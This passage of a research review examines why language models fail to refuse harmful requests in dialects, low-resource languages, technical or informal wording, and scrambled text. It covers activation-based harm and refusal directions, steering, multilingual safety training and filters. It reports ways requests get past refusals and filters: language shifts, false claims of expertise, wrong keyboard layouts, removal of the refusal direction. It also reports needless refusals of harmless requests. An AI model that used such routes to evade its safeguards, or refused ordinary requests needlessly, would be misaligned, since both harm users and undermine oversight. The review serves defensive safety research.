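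The technical-terms versions in SORRY-Bench come closest to a paired test of the same hazard in plain and professional wording. But the technical wording also makes the user seem better qualified, and it may call for a more difficult answer. If a model answers the technical version more often, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and treated the user as a professional with a good reason to ask. A harder question could also produce a less usable answer, making the model look safer than it is. Latif and colleagues' average for writing styles combines technical terms with five other styles, so it can't show the effect of technical terms alone.

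Studies of medical, scientific and legal requests test parts of this problem, but none compares plain and professional wordings of the same hazardous request while holding difficulty and apparent expertise constant.

A better test could ask the question about naproxen and apixaban in plain words and in technical words, with each version sent once by a relative and once by a nurse. All four versions would ask for the same information, to keep the difficulty roughly constant, and all four should get a warning about bleeding. In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model what happens when someone takes the two drugs together. If the model cannot name the risk from the technical terms, it has missed the danger. If it can name the risk but leaves out the warning mainly when the user is a nurse, the user's apparent expertise is the better explanation.

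Some professional requests get unsafe answers even when the danger is easy to see. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tested a medical model on 20 openly unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data or withholding information from patients. The model refused 14 and complied with six. Unfamiliar terms are unlikely to explain failures on requests this plain. The sample is too small to estimate how often the model complies with such requests.

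The form of a request can also matter. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reworded 32 requests to carry out misconduct as questions about whether the act was acceptable. Across eight models, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The models therefore seem to have recognised many of these acts as wrong when the question raised the issue, but still helped when the user simply asked for the work. The comparison is not exact, because declining a task is different from calling an act unacceptable. Even so, it suggests that a model's compliance with a specialist request is weak evidence that it failed to recognise the harm.

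### When the user seems to be an expert

If apparent expertise explains why models answer technical requests, a user who claims to be a professional should get more answers. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, a false claim of professional authority made Qwen much more likely to comply with requests related to eating disorders, but Gemma still mostly refused. The claim did not make the requests harder to understand, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why Qwen complied more often.

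*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found the opposite with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Four small open models refused these prompts more often when a statement claiming legal authority was added. The paper suggests that the prompts were already close to being refused and that the statement pushed them past that point. A reference to criminal law may make the user sound more qualified but also make the request sound more dangerous.

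The effect was much weaker in German than in French, although both languages have plenty of training text. It also varied between models and kinds of request. Apparent expertise can therefore raise or lower refusals, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from results for technical wording. Both studies tested explicit claims about the user. Technical vocabulary only hints at expertise, so its effect may be smaller or different.

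Models may also wrongly refuse medical questions, because ordinary clinical language often includes alarming words. *CLINIC* (2025) includes a method for writing safe questions about killing cancer cells, managing suicidal thoughts or giving opioids in palliative care, to test whether models refuse them because of the words alone. A doctor can sometimes rephrase such a question, but the legal study suggests that explaining its purpose could make a refusal more likely.

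## How a recognised harm fails to produce a refusal

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, because recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. Researchers try to find out which step fails by measuring the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token of the request.

When a model receives the question "How can I get into my ex's email without her knowing?", it first splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of a few thousand numbers. Its layers, about thirty in a small model, then update each list using the tokens that came before. The early layers mostly deal with words and spelling. By the middle layers, the numbers also reflect the meaning of the whole question and contain a signal that is usually stronger for harmful requests. Further computation uses that signal to favour an opening word such as "Sorry" or "Sure", and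 the rest of the reply usually follows from the opening.

Any of these steps could fail when the question is in a dialect. Partial comprehension, such as missing the phrase about secrecy, would weaken the harm signal. If the model recognises the harm as clearly as it does in standard English but still does not refuse, the failure must be in a later step.

### The harmfulness score

To find the signal, researchers record a model's activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, always at the same layer and token position. Let μ_H be the average for the harmful set and μ_N the average for the harmless set. The harmfulness direction is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1:

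v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new request x, with activations h(x), then has the harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v

The score is higher the further the activations lie towards the harmful side. Researchers usually calculate a refusal direction in the same way, except that they pick the layer and position where the direction most influences refusals.

Suppose that a model refuses any request scoring above 6, a threshold that works well in English. The scores in this table are invented.

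| Variety | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Dialect A | 3, 4, 5, 7 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Dialect B | 0, 3, 4, 7 | −1, 1, 2, 5 | 1 of 4 |

The model refuses equally rarely in both dialects, but for different reasons. In dialect A, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. In dialect B the scores overlap, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 2.5, for example, would catch three of the harmful requests but also refuse a harmless one. The usual measure of separation is AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 100% for English and dialect A, and 69% for dialect B.

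Partial comprehension could play a part in the Dialect A results, even though they look like a pure failure to act. Harmless requests score 3 points lower in Dialect A than in English, and harmful ones score 5 points lower. The 3-point drop common to both could be a side effect of unfamiliar writing. The further 2-point drop for harmful requests could mean that the model recognised less of the harm, though still enough to rank the requests correctly.

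### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the user's last word and mark the start of the model's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token. They focused mainly on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

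In the model's internal representations, harmful requests that it answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the last formatting token they lay closer to harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seems to represent harm first and its decision whether to refuse a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues also found that the directions at the two positions were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a similarity of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

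*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things by asking models if a harmless instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The paper concluded that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words of refusal. If so, it could have produced "No" whatever the model's judgement was, so the test is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction.

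The harm signal also contains information that the model's refusals do not use. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier on this signal and tested it on harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording. It caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. *HARC* (2026) reports that training models to link the two directions more closely made them safer, as we would expect if a weak link were part of the problem. These experiments show that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but they were not designed to explain differences between languages.

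### Twenty-three languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for the same gap between recognition and refusal across languages. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Ten languages each made up more than 1% of it, seven between 0.1% and 1%, and six less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They then gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. The table shows the percentage the models refused.

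| Model | Harmful, high tier | Harmful, medium tier | Harmful, low tier | Harmless, low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

In a few cases, the models refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of the harmful requests and 39.8% of the harmless ones.

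The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-tier languages and used it to score requests in all 23. AUC was above 85% in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including several where the model seldom refused. But as in dialect A, harmful requests in the low tier scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range that leads to a refusal in English or French.

The direction affects refusals as well as predicting harm. When Aziz and colleagues removed it in the high-tier languages, refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it in low-tier languages brought back many of the missing refusals. Refusals peaked at a larger addition in these languages than in the high-tier ones, as expected from their lower starting scores.

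However, the title's conclusion that models represent the harm but fail to act on it depends on what the direction measures. The researchers measured the direction at the final token, in the layer where removing it most reduced refusals. That token may be the last formatting token, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse rather than the recognition of harm. If so, a low score could mean that the model was leaning only slightly towards refusing, which would be weaker evidence of how well it had recognised the harm.

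As in Minionese, some of the non-refusals may be misunderstandings, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was instructed to count irrelevant and garbled replies as non-refusals. Human labels for 600 replies matched the judge's 92.5% of the time, and most of the judge's errors were counting non-refusals as refusals. But the human labels also recorded only whether the model refused, not whether it understood the request.

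### Repairing refusals with a classifier

If a model already has the information it needs, a small adjustment might restore its refusals without retraining. Aziz and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the high-tier languages, using ten harmfulness directions instead of one. They then set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes that direction when the classifier labels it harmless, to prevent a needless refusal.

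They compared this with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations, and used the same training data for all three. Selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The table gives averages for the six low-tier languages and three models.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
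|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

Unlike CAST, the new method is clearly better than leaving the models alone. The comparison with AdaSteer is less fair than it looks, because AdaSteer scored 6.8 only after being retrained on the shared data. The version its developers released averages about 29, according to the paper's figures for each language.

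In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came from acting on the classifier's label rather than from finding the right threshold for each language. Without any examples in the target language, the classifier raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma. Adding examples raised it by only about four more points in each. The threshold explanation fits Llama better, because its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without the examples and rose to 41.5 with them.

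The addition is also larger than the shortfall it is meant to correct, because it is roughly the whole distance between harmless and harmful scores in the high-tier languages. In the invented example, harmful requests lost 5 points but the addition would be about 9, enough to take a harmless request in dialect A from 0 to well past the threshold. The restored refusals therefore show that a strong push along this direction makes a model refuse, but not that recovering the 5 lost points would have been enough.

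Even the strong push did not always produce a refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still went unrefused as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of such requests as harmful. Amharic was the extreme case, where the classifier labelled 84% of harmful requests correctly but Qwen refused only 32%. Some of Qwen's Amharic replies may have been neither refusals nor answers. Native speakers who read the same model's Amharic output for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found severely corrupted text.

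### Evidence for a weaker signal

According to an earlier explanation, the failure occurs before the refusal step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied refusal in 14 languages and found that a refusal direction computed from English requests also controlled refusals in the others. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well, and the directions were all roughly parallel. Models therefore seem to use the same refusal mechanism across languages, but they separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. Their representations of the two groups lay closer together, and the harmful requests they answered lay between the groups.

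Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, the separation score that Ivanova later used. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.50 in English to 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. But the score is a poor guide to whether Llama will refuse. Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German, but 83% of those in Yoruba, which had a higher score of 0.32. The researchers attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a tight group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

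This account and the one by Aziz and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, although both studies used these three models and overlapping sets of requests. A silhouette score uses all the thousands of numbers in an activation, while a harmfulness score uses a single direction, so two groups of activations can lie close together overall and still differ reliably along that direction.

The results from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile. They had native speakers correct translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then write a second version of each that suited local usage. For each language, they computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how far it extended along the English refusal direction. A result of 100% would mean that harm shifts the activations as far along that direction as it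 does in English.

For the direct translations, the result was under 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili, at 27%, and native speakers also judged that it refused comparatively well in Swahili. The locally worded versions gave similar results. For the direct translations, the result was negative in six of the 12 combinations, meaning that harmful requests scored lower than harmless text on average. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in Swahili and Amharic with two of the same models.

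The harmless text may explain the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues took all their harmful questions from a safety test, their harmless Twi from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and their harmless Hausa, Swahili and Amharic from general collections of instructions. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences between those sources, such as topic and length. If these differ from the ones in English, they could hide a harm signal that the languages share. They would also make the two harmful versions in each language look alike, and their measured similarity was at least 0.95.

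Oppong and colleagues conclude that models often understand a harmful request but do not connect it to refusal, though they call their evidence correlational. They cite a case in which Mistral offered, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. But they also noted that the model had only a "limited understanding" of the request, and the reply broke off before it gave anything usable. The case could equally be an example of partial comprehension.

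### What the scores may be picking up

Aziz and colleagues have the reverse problem. They took their harmful requests mostly from AdvBench and similar collections, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They translated the same requests into every language, so any difference in style between the collections could carry over too. A direction that separated requests by style would then appear to separate them by harm in all 23 languages.

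Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English activations to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to nine other languages. One test used AdvBench and Alpaca, where prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 69%. The other used XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. There, length alone gave an AUC of 53%, close to guessing.

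Aziz and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, so the results can be compared. The last two columns give the AUC of Balani and Panda's probe.

| Language | Harmful requests refused | AUC, unrelated harmless prompts | AUC, similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 100% | 99.7% |
| French | 85.1% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Chinese | 81.3% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 100% | 96.1% |
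| Hindi | 66.3% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 97.7% | 56.1% |

When the harmless prompts are unrelated to the harmful ones, the probe separates the two almost perfectly in every language, which makes the missing refusals look like a failure to act on recognised harm. When the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, the probe's accuracy falls across languages in nearly the same order as the refusal rate. It is close to guessing in Amharic, and in Swahili it still identifies many of the harmful prompts, but far fewer than in English. Partial comprehension, in which a model detects an alarming topic but misses the detail that makes one request harmful and another harmless, would produce this pattern.

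The match does not prove that weaker recognition causes the missing refusals, since both could result from less training text. Balani and Panda found the same pattern in Aya Expanse 8B, and poor translation does not fully explain it. By their measure, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, yet the probe's AUC fell by 21 points in Telugu and by only 4 and 2 points in Arabic and Vietnamese. Telugu words also split into many more tokens. Token splitting explained about half of the difference between resource tiers, but nine languages were too few to separate its effect from that of resource tier.

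The experiment changed more than the paper's title implies. Both the harmless and the harmful prompts differed between the tests, so subtler harmful prompts may explain part of the fall. The paper also describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe, apparently by mistake. Still, when Ifebi and colleagues tested probes on closely matched pairs of requests, the probes also performed close to chance in Yoruba and Zulu.

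Probes can rely on surface cues in English too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy, close to the probes' 98% or more. They then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions in two of the collections, accuracy recovered to 83–100%, so the probes had been reacting largely to form.

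Reading the score at the end of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues did, does not avoid the problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at that position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the scores depended on which token ended the instruction. That can happen when harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, for example when only one kind usually ends with a full stop.

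### Varieties close to a larger language

None of these studies measured harmfulness scores for English dialects, mixed languages or slang. The closest evidence comes from IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, so they should carry fewer traces of machine translation. Aziz and colleagues found that unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of the prompts across the five varieties, although their classifier missed only about 5%. The repair raised refusals to between 60% and 89%.

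That is a wide gap between detecting harm and refusing, but IndoSafety contains no harmless prompts. The researchers again used Alpaca for comparison and did not test whether the classifier would also flag harmless Javanese questions on the same sensitive topics. Versions of the classifier made the most errors on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots, where prompts seldom contain alarming words. Some of those prompts may also call for a careful answer instead of a refusal. If so, the unmodified models were safer than their refusal rates suggest. These rates combine all five language varieties, so they cannot show whether colloquial Indonesian is riskier than formal Indonesian.

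The step that fails probably depends on how well a model reads the text. In Bin Safi's tests, most requests in forms that the models read poorly never triggered the usual refusal mechanism, whereas Ivanova found that the same mechanism operates in Belarusian and English. In Arabic and Hindi, Balani and Panda's probe still distinguished most harmful prompts from similar harmless ones, so missed harm alone would be unlikely to explain a large loss of refusals in languages that a model reads this well. From English to Arabic, Qwen's refusals fell by 7 percentage points and the probe's AUC by only 4. From English to Hindi, refusals fell by 23 points and the AUC by only 7.

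## Training and filters that cover more ways of writing

When a model refuses the question about an ex's email in English but answers it in Scots, the right remedy depends on why. If the model cannot read "wi'oot her kennin", it needs more practice at reading Scots, and more safety examples will not help. If it understands the phrase and answers anyway, it needs the safety examples instead.

| What fails | How a developer could tell | Remedy |
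|---|---|---|
| The model loses the meaning | It cannot restate the request, or its reply is off topic | Train it on more text in that variety |
| The harm signal is too weak | Harmful requests still score above harmless ones, but below the usual threshold | Set a separate threshold for that variety |
| The model recognises the harm but does not refuse | It labels the request harmful when asked, then answers it | Add safety examples in that variety |

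A developer who cannot change the model can put a filter in front of it.

Setting a new threshold is the easiest remedy, but it added little in two of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested. It would also do little if, as Oppong and colleagues concluded, harmful requests in some languages are only weakly connected to the English refusal direction.

### Better reading on its own

A model that learns to read a new way of writing may become able to help with harmful requests written that way before it learns to refuse them. This happened with Llama 3 8B when Li and colleagues taught it a code using only harmless text.

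Something similar may happen with real languages. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) trained a Llama 3 model on harmless text in Newari, a language of Nepal. The model then gave unsafe answers to 44% of harmful requests in Newari and 32% in English. The paper's main results omit the model's rates before this training, so they cannot show how much safety it lost. Better comprehension is also unlikely to explain any loss in English, which the model could already read. Further training of any kind can weaken refusals, so developers who adapt a model to a new language need to retest its safety in the old ones too.

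Better comprehension does not always make a model more dangerous. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into requests in African languages, the models deflected less often. Harmful answers rose for some combinations of model and language, but stayed level or fell for others. The outcome seems to depend on how safety training taught the model to respond to requests it understands.

A model that recognises harmful prompts well may still respond to them unsafely. Azime and colleagues tested AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages. When it labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, its F1 score was 91%, the best of any open model they tested. When it had to reply to prompts, though, it scored only 55 out of 100 for safety in the African languages, compared with 77 in English. The two scores measure different things, but this model probably needs training in how to respond more than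 in how to recognise harm.

### Safety examples in more forms

Developers usually provide that practice by rewriting harmful requests in the new variety and pairing each one with a refusal. They also add harmless requests with similar wording, paired with helpful answers, and then adjust the model to make these replies more likely. Without the harmless requests, the model could learn to refuse anything in that variety.

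Producing the examples is hard because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this by removing the harmful words before translation. With the email question, a model would translate "How can I get into my ex's email ___?" and then fill the gap with "without her knowing" or "now that she has asked me to". They also filled some gaps with local organisations, events and groups. They turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

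They trained several models on refusals and helpful answers, then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies it has written. The table shows results for three models on separate requests in 60 languages.

| Model and stage | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| after safety examples | 4.3% | 28.4% |
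| after preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| after safety examples | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| after preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| after safety examples | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| after preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The examples greatly reduced harmful answers in all three models, but they also made Olmo refuse ten times as many harmless requests. Preference training reversed only a third of that increase. The true rate of needless refusals may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Llama's score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 84% to 69%.

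Neuwinger and colleagues report that models improved almost as much in languages left out of training as in those included, which is good evidence that the safety training generalised across languages. But the test prompts came from the same templating process as the training prompts, so the models may have learned to recognise the templates as well as the harm. On an outside test of toxic writing in several languages, two of the four instruction-tuned models improved after the full training and two got worse. That test measures a somewhat different skill, but the results suggest that the gains may not carry over fully to other kinds of prompt.

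The benefit of training only in languages with plenty of text varies between models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after such training, 1.2% of attacks in a multilingual version of AdvBench succeeded against Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% succeeded against Qwen3 8B. On a second multilingual test, 23.4% of attacks succeeded against Qwen.

The format of the training examples also matters. Azime and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen model on pairs of prompts and suitable replies, and its safety score in African languages rose from 51 to 74. When they instead trained it to write a safety label and a category of harm before each reply, the score fell to 39. The format made less difference for another model, Tiny Aya Earth, whose score rose from 50 to 69 with plain replies and to 66 with labels. The tests used new scenarios, but every language in them was also in the training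 data.

### Asking for the same decision

Safety examples teach a model how to respond to each request separately, so it can still refuse one wording and answer another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models made contradictory decisions about paraphrases of the same request, and that average refusal rates could hide this. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, at least 60% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates that it answered unsafely with only some fillings.

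Consistency training penalises a model for treating two versions of a request differently. A model can avoid the penalty by answering every version or by refusing everything, so the training needs one version with a reliable response for the others to match.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used the model's own behaviour in English as the standard. One copy of the model, the student, sees a request only in the target language. A second copy, the teacher, also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before replying in the target language. Training reduces the average of

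D( p(next word | x, reply so far) ‖ p(next word | x, x_en, C, reply so far) )

over all the words in a reply. Here x is the request in the target language, x_en is the English version and C is the instruction. The first probability comes from the student and the second from the teacher, and D measures how much they differ. Only the student changes. The method gives more weight to words where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees.

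The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows failure rates in three of the six languages left out of training, for the version of the method that trains on replies written by the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning used ready-made safe replies.

| Model and language | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Korean | 17% | 5% | 2% |
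| Llama 3 8B, Javanese | 39% | 6% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, Swahili | 70% | 51% | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B, Javanese | 20% | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 95% | 96% | 64% |

For Llama, the fall in Swahili was very large, and the model kept nearly all its general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning did better in Javanese, but it was a weak baseline because it cut Llama's score on a multilingual exam from 48% to 18%, which is worse than guessing.

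A failure in this study means either an unsafe or an unusable reply, which makes the Qwen results harder to interpret. Qwen still failed on 64% of the Swahili requests, giving unusable replies to 57% and unsafe replies to only 7%. It could reason safely about these requests in English but could not write a sensible answer in Swahili. More safety training would do little to fix that, because Qwen needs to learn more Swahili. Its safety would then need to be tested again.

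Qin and colleagues measured general ability with exam questions and mathematics, so their tests would not show whether the model refused more harmless requests that look harmful. The method also depends on good translations and on a model that is already safe in English, because any mistake the model makes in English would spread to the other languages.

These studies left whole languages out of training. None trained on a standard language while leaving out a related dialect, slang or ordinary misspellings, which would be a more direct test of inputs close to the training data. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test when they added dialect to an image filter's training examples, but they included the dialects they tested.

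### Filters for altered text

Filters provide some evidence on kinds of writing left out of training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small filter for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. The filter's training data included both harmful and harmless examples with random capitals, inserted symbols and other changes, so that it would not learn to treat the changes as a sign of harm.

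The table shows its errors on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, before and after five of the eight changes in the test.

| Form of the request | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Change used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% | 4.1% | – |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% | No |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% | No |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% | Yes |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% | Yes |
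| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 30.7% | No |

The filter missed the most harm in text rewritten informally, a form that was absent from its training and is probably the closest of these forms to everyday writing. This fits the idea that filters are weakest on text that resembles ordinary language but differs from their training examples. The filter may have failed to understand the informal wording, or the rewriting may have made some requests sound less harmful. Lower case was also absent from training but caused almost no trouble, so a form of writing isn't difficult for the filter just because it is new.

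Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English (wrong keyboard layout) turns every word into a string of unrelated letters. In an earlier version of the filter, leaving this change out of training raised the share of harmful requests missed from 36% to 63%, so training on other kinds of altered text did not make up for the omission.

Oblakov and colleagues tried to reduce both false alarms and misses in six further rounds of training data, but improving one kept making the other worse. One round cut false alarms on a hard English test from 61% to 20%, but it raised misses on altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%, and they rejected it. A filter that understands text better may face a milder trade-off. Across all the altered requests, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 5% of harmless ones and missed 15% of harmful ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rates were both 13%. Qwen3Guard 8B, the larger filter,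 took about ten times as long to run. But size alone does not guarantee fewer errors. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model that the team considered using as a teacher flagged 83% of the harmless wrong-keyboard text, while their small filter flagged 25%.

The team wrote the Russian tests and used them during development, so these results may overstate the filter's performance. Across a wider set of 19 test groups, the filter flagged 27% of harmless text and missed 16% of harmful text.

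Azime and colleagues built a still smaller filter, with 270 million parameters, from a model already trained on African languages. It performed about as well as Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger. But ShieldGemma is a weak baseline here. Its average F1 in the African languages was 53%, and random guessing would score around 50% because about half the prompts were harmful. Among existing filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most of the others flagged too much harmless text. The comparison with ShieldGemma uses only F1, so it does not show which of these errors the new filter makes more often.

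A filter can also check the model's reply instead of the request. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found that a simple classifier could detect unsafe replies effectively, although the defences they tried worked better for some languages and models than for others. Reply filters could especially suit dialects, since models often answer dialect in the standard language, as they did in SalamahBench. But reply filters also raise false alarms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in a set of replies to manipulative prompts.

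### Translating or normalizing first

Another option is to convert unfamiliar text into a standard form before checking it. This helps when the translator handles the variety better than the filter does and the translation still states the harmful content plainly. Lemofouet and colleagues' review describes a study in which translating text into English and then classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The benefit depends on how accurate the conversion is, as in Bin Safi's decoding test.

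Translation can also remove the harmful meaning from a message. If a translator renders the insult "banana" as the name of a fruit, the filter receives a harmless sentence. A translator that misses "wi'oot her kennin" would pass on only an ordinary question about email. The partial comprehension would then be in the translator instead of the main model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which context-dependent harms changed meaning in translation. They also note that the developers of LionGuard 2, the Singaporean filter, got worse results when its training data included examples that had simply been translated.

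Asking the main model to normalize the request is no more dependable. In *SpeechJBB*, a defensive instruction that included this step slightly raised refusals in most models, but it also increased deflections and did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. When the researchers kept the instruction and added nonsense words to the speech, some models refused less often than they had with neither.

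Checking both the original and the translation would catch some harmful requests that one check alone would miss. If each check missed 10% of harmful requests and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if each also flagged 5% of harmless requests, together they would flag almost 10%. In practice the errors would overlap, so adding a second check would catch fewer extra harmful requests than this and wrongly flag fewer extra harmless ones.

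### The cost to dialect speakers

Small differences in false alarm rates affect many people because most messages are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 messages are harmful. At HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rates for Russian in Latin letters, a filter would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,300 harmless messages, compared with about 530 if the same people wrote in Cyrillic. Ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms than these test prompts, many of which concern sensitive topics. Even so, people who write Russian in Latin letters could be wrongly flagged more than twice as often as people who ask the same things in Cyrillic.

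Xu argues that flagging all dialect would be discriminatory, although treating all unfamiliar wording as suspicious could reduce the number of harmful requests that a system misses. Xu suggests interpreting the meaning first and reviewing the cases where the system is uncertain. That is fairer than blocking a whole variety, but systems are likely to be uncertain more often about dialects they interpret poorly, so dialect speakers would still wait longer for answers and have more of their messages read by reviewers. Developers can measure that burden by counting false alarms separately for each variety, using real harmless messages from its speakers.

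## What the evidence implies for theories of generalization

The right remedy for missing refusals depends on what safety training teaches a model, and theories about this predict different failures on unfamiliar text.

### Four accounts of a missing refusal

A model may have learned to refuse certain words and phrases, such as "without her knowing", without connecting them to harm. It may have a concept of harm that works across languages but a refusal threshold that suits only English. It may be able to read and answer many kinds of text that its safety training never covered (mismatched generalization). Or it may have misunderstood some or all of the request.

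| Account | Scots | English mixed with Spanish | A language the model barely reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface patterns | Refuses only if the telltale words survive | Refuses only if the telltale words are familiar | Almost never refuses |
| Misplaced threshold | Loses a few refusals, which a new threshold restores | Loses some refusals, which a new threshold restores | Loses many refusals, though harmful requests still score higher |
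| Abilities outrun safety training | Answers harmful requests it fully understands | Answers harmful requests it fully understands | Does little harm until it learns the language |
| Poor comprehension | Changes little, unless it misses the intent | Answers or deflects, depending on what it misses | Deflects, with little usable harm |

Classifiers trained on models' activations responded largely to the form of a request, which gives the surface account some support. But if refusals depended on alarming words, hiding those words should increase harmful answers the most. In Mistral 7B, translating the two most toxic words of a question into Bengali left the rate of harmful answers about the same as in English.

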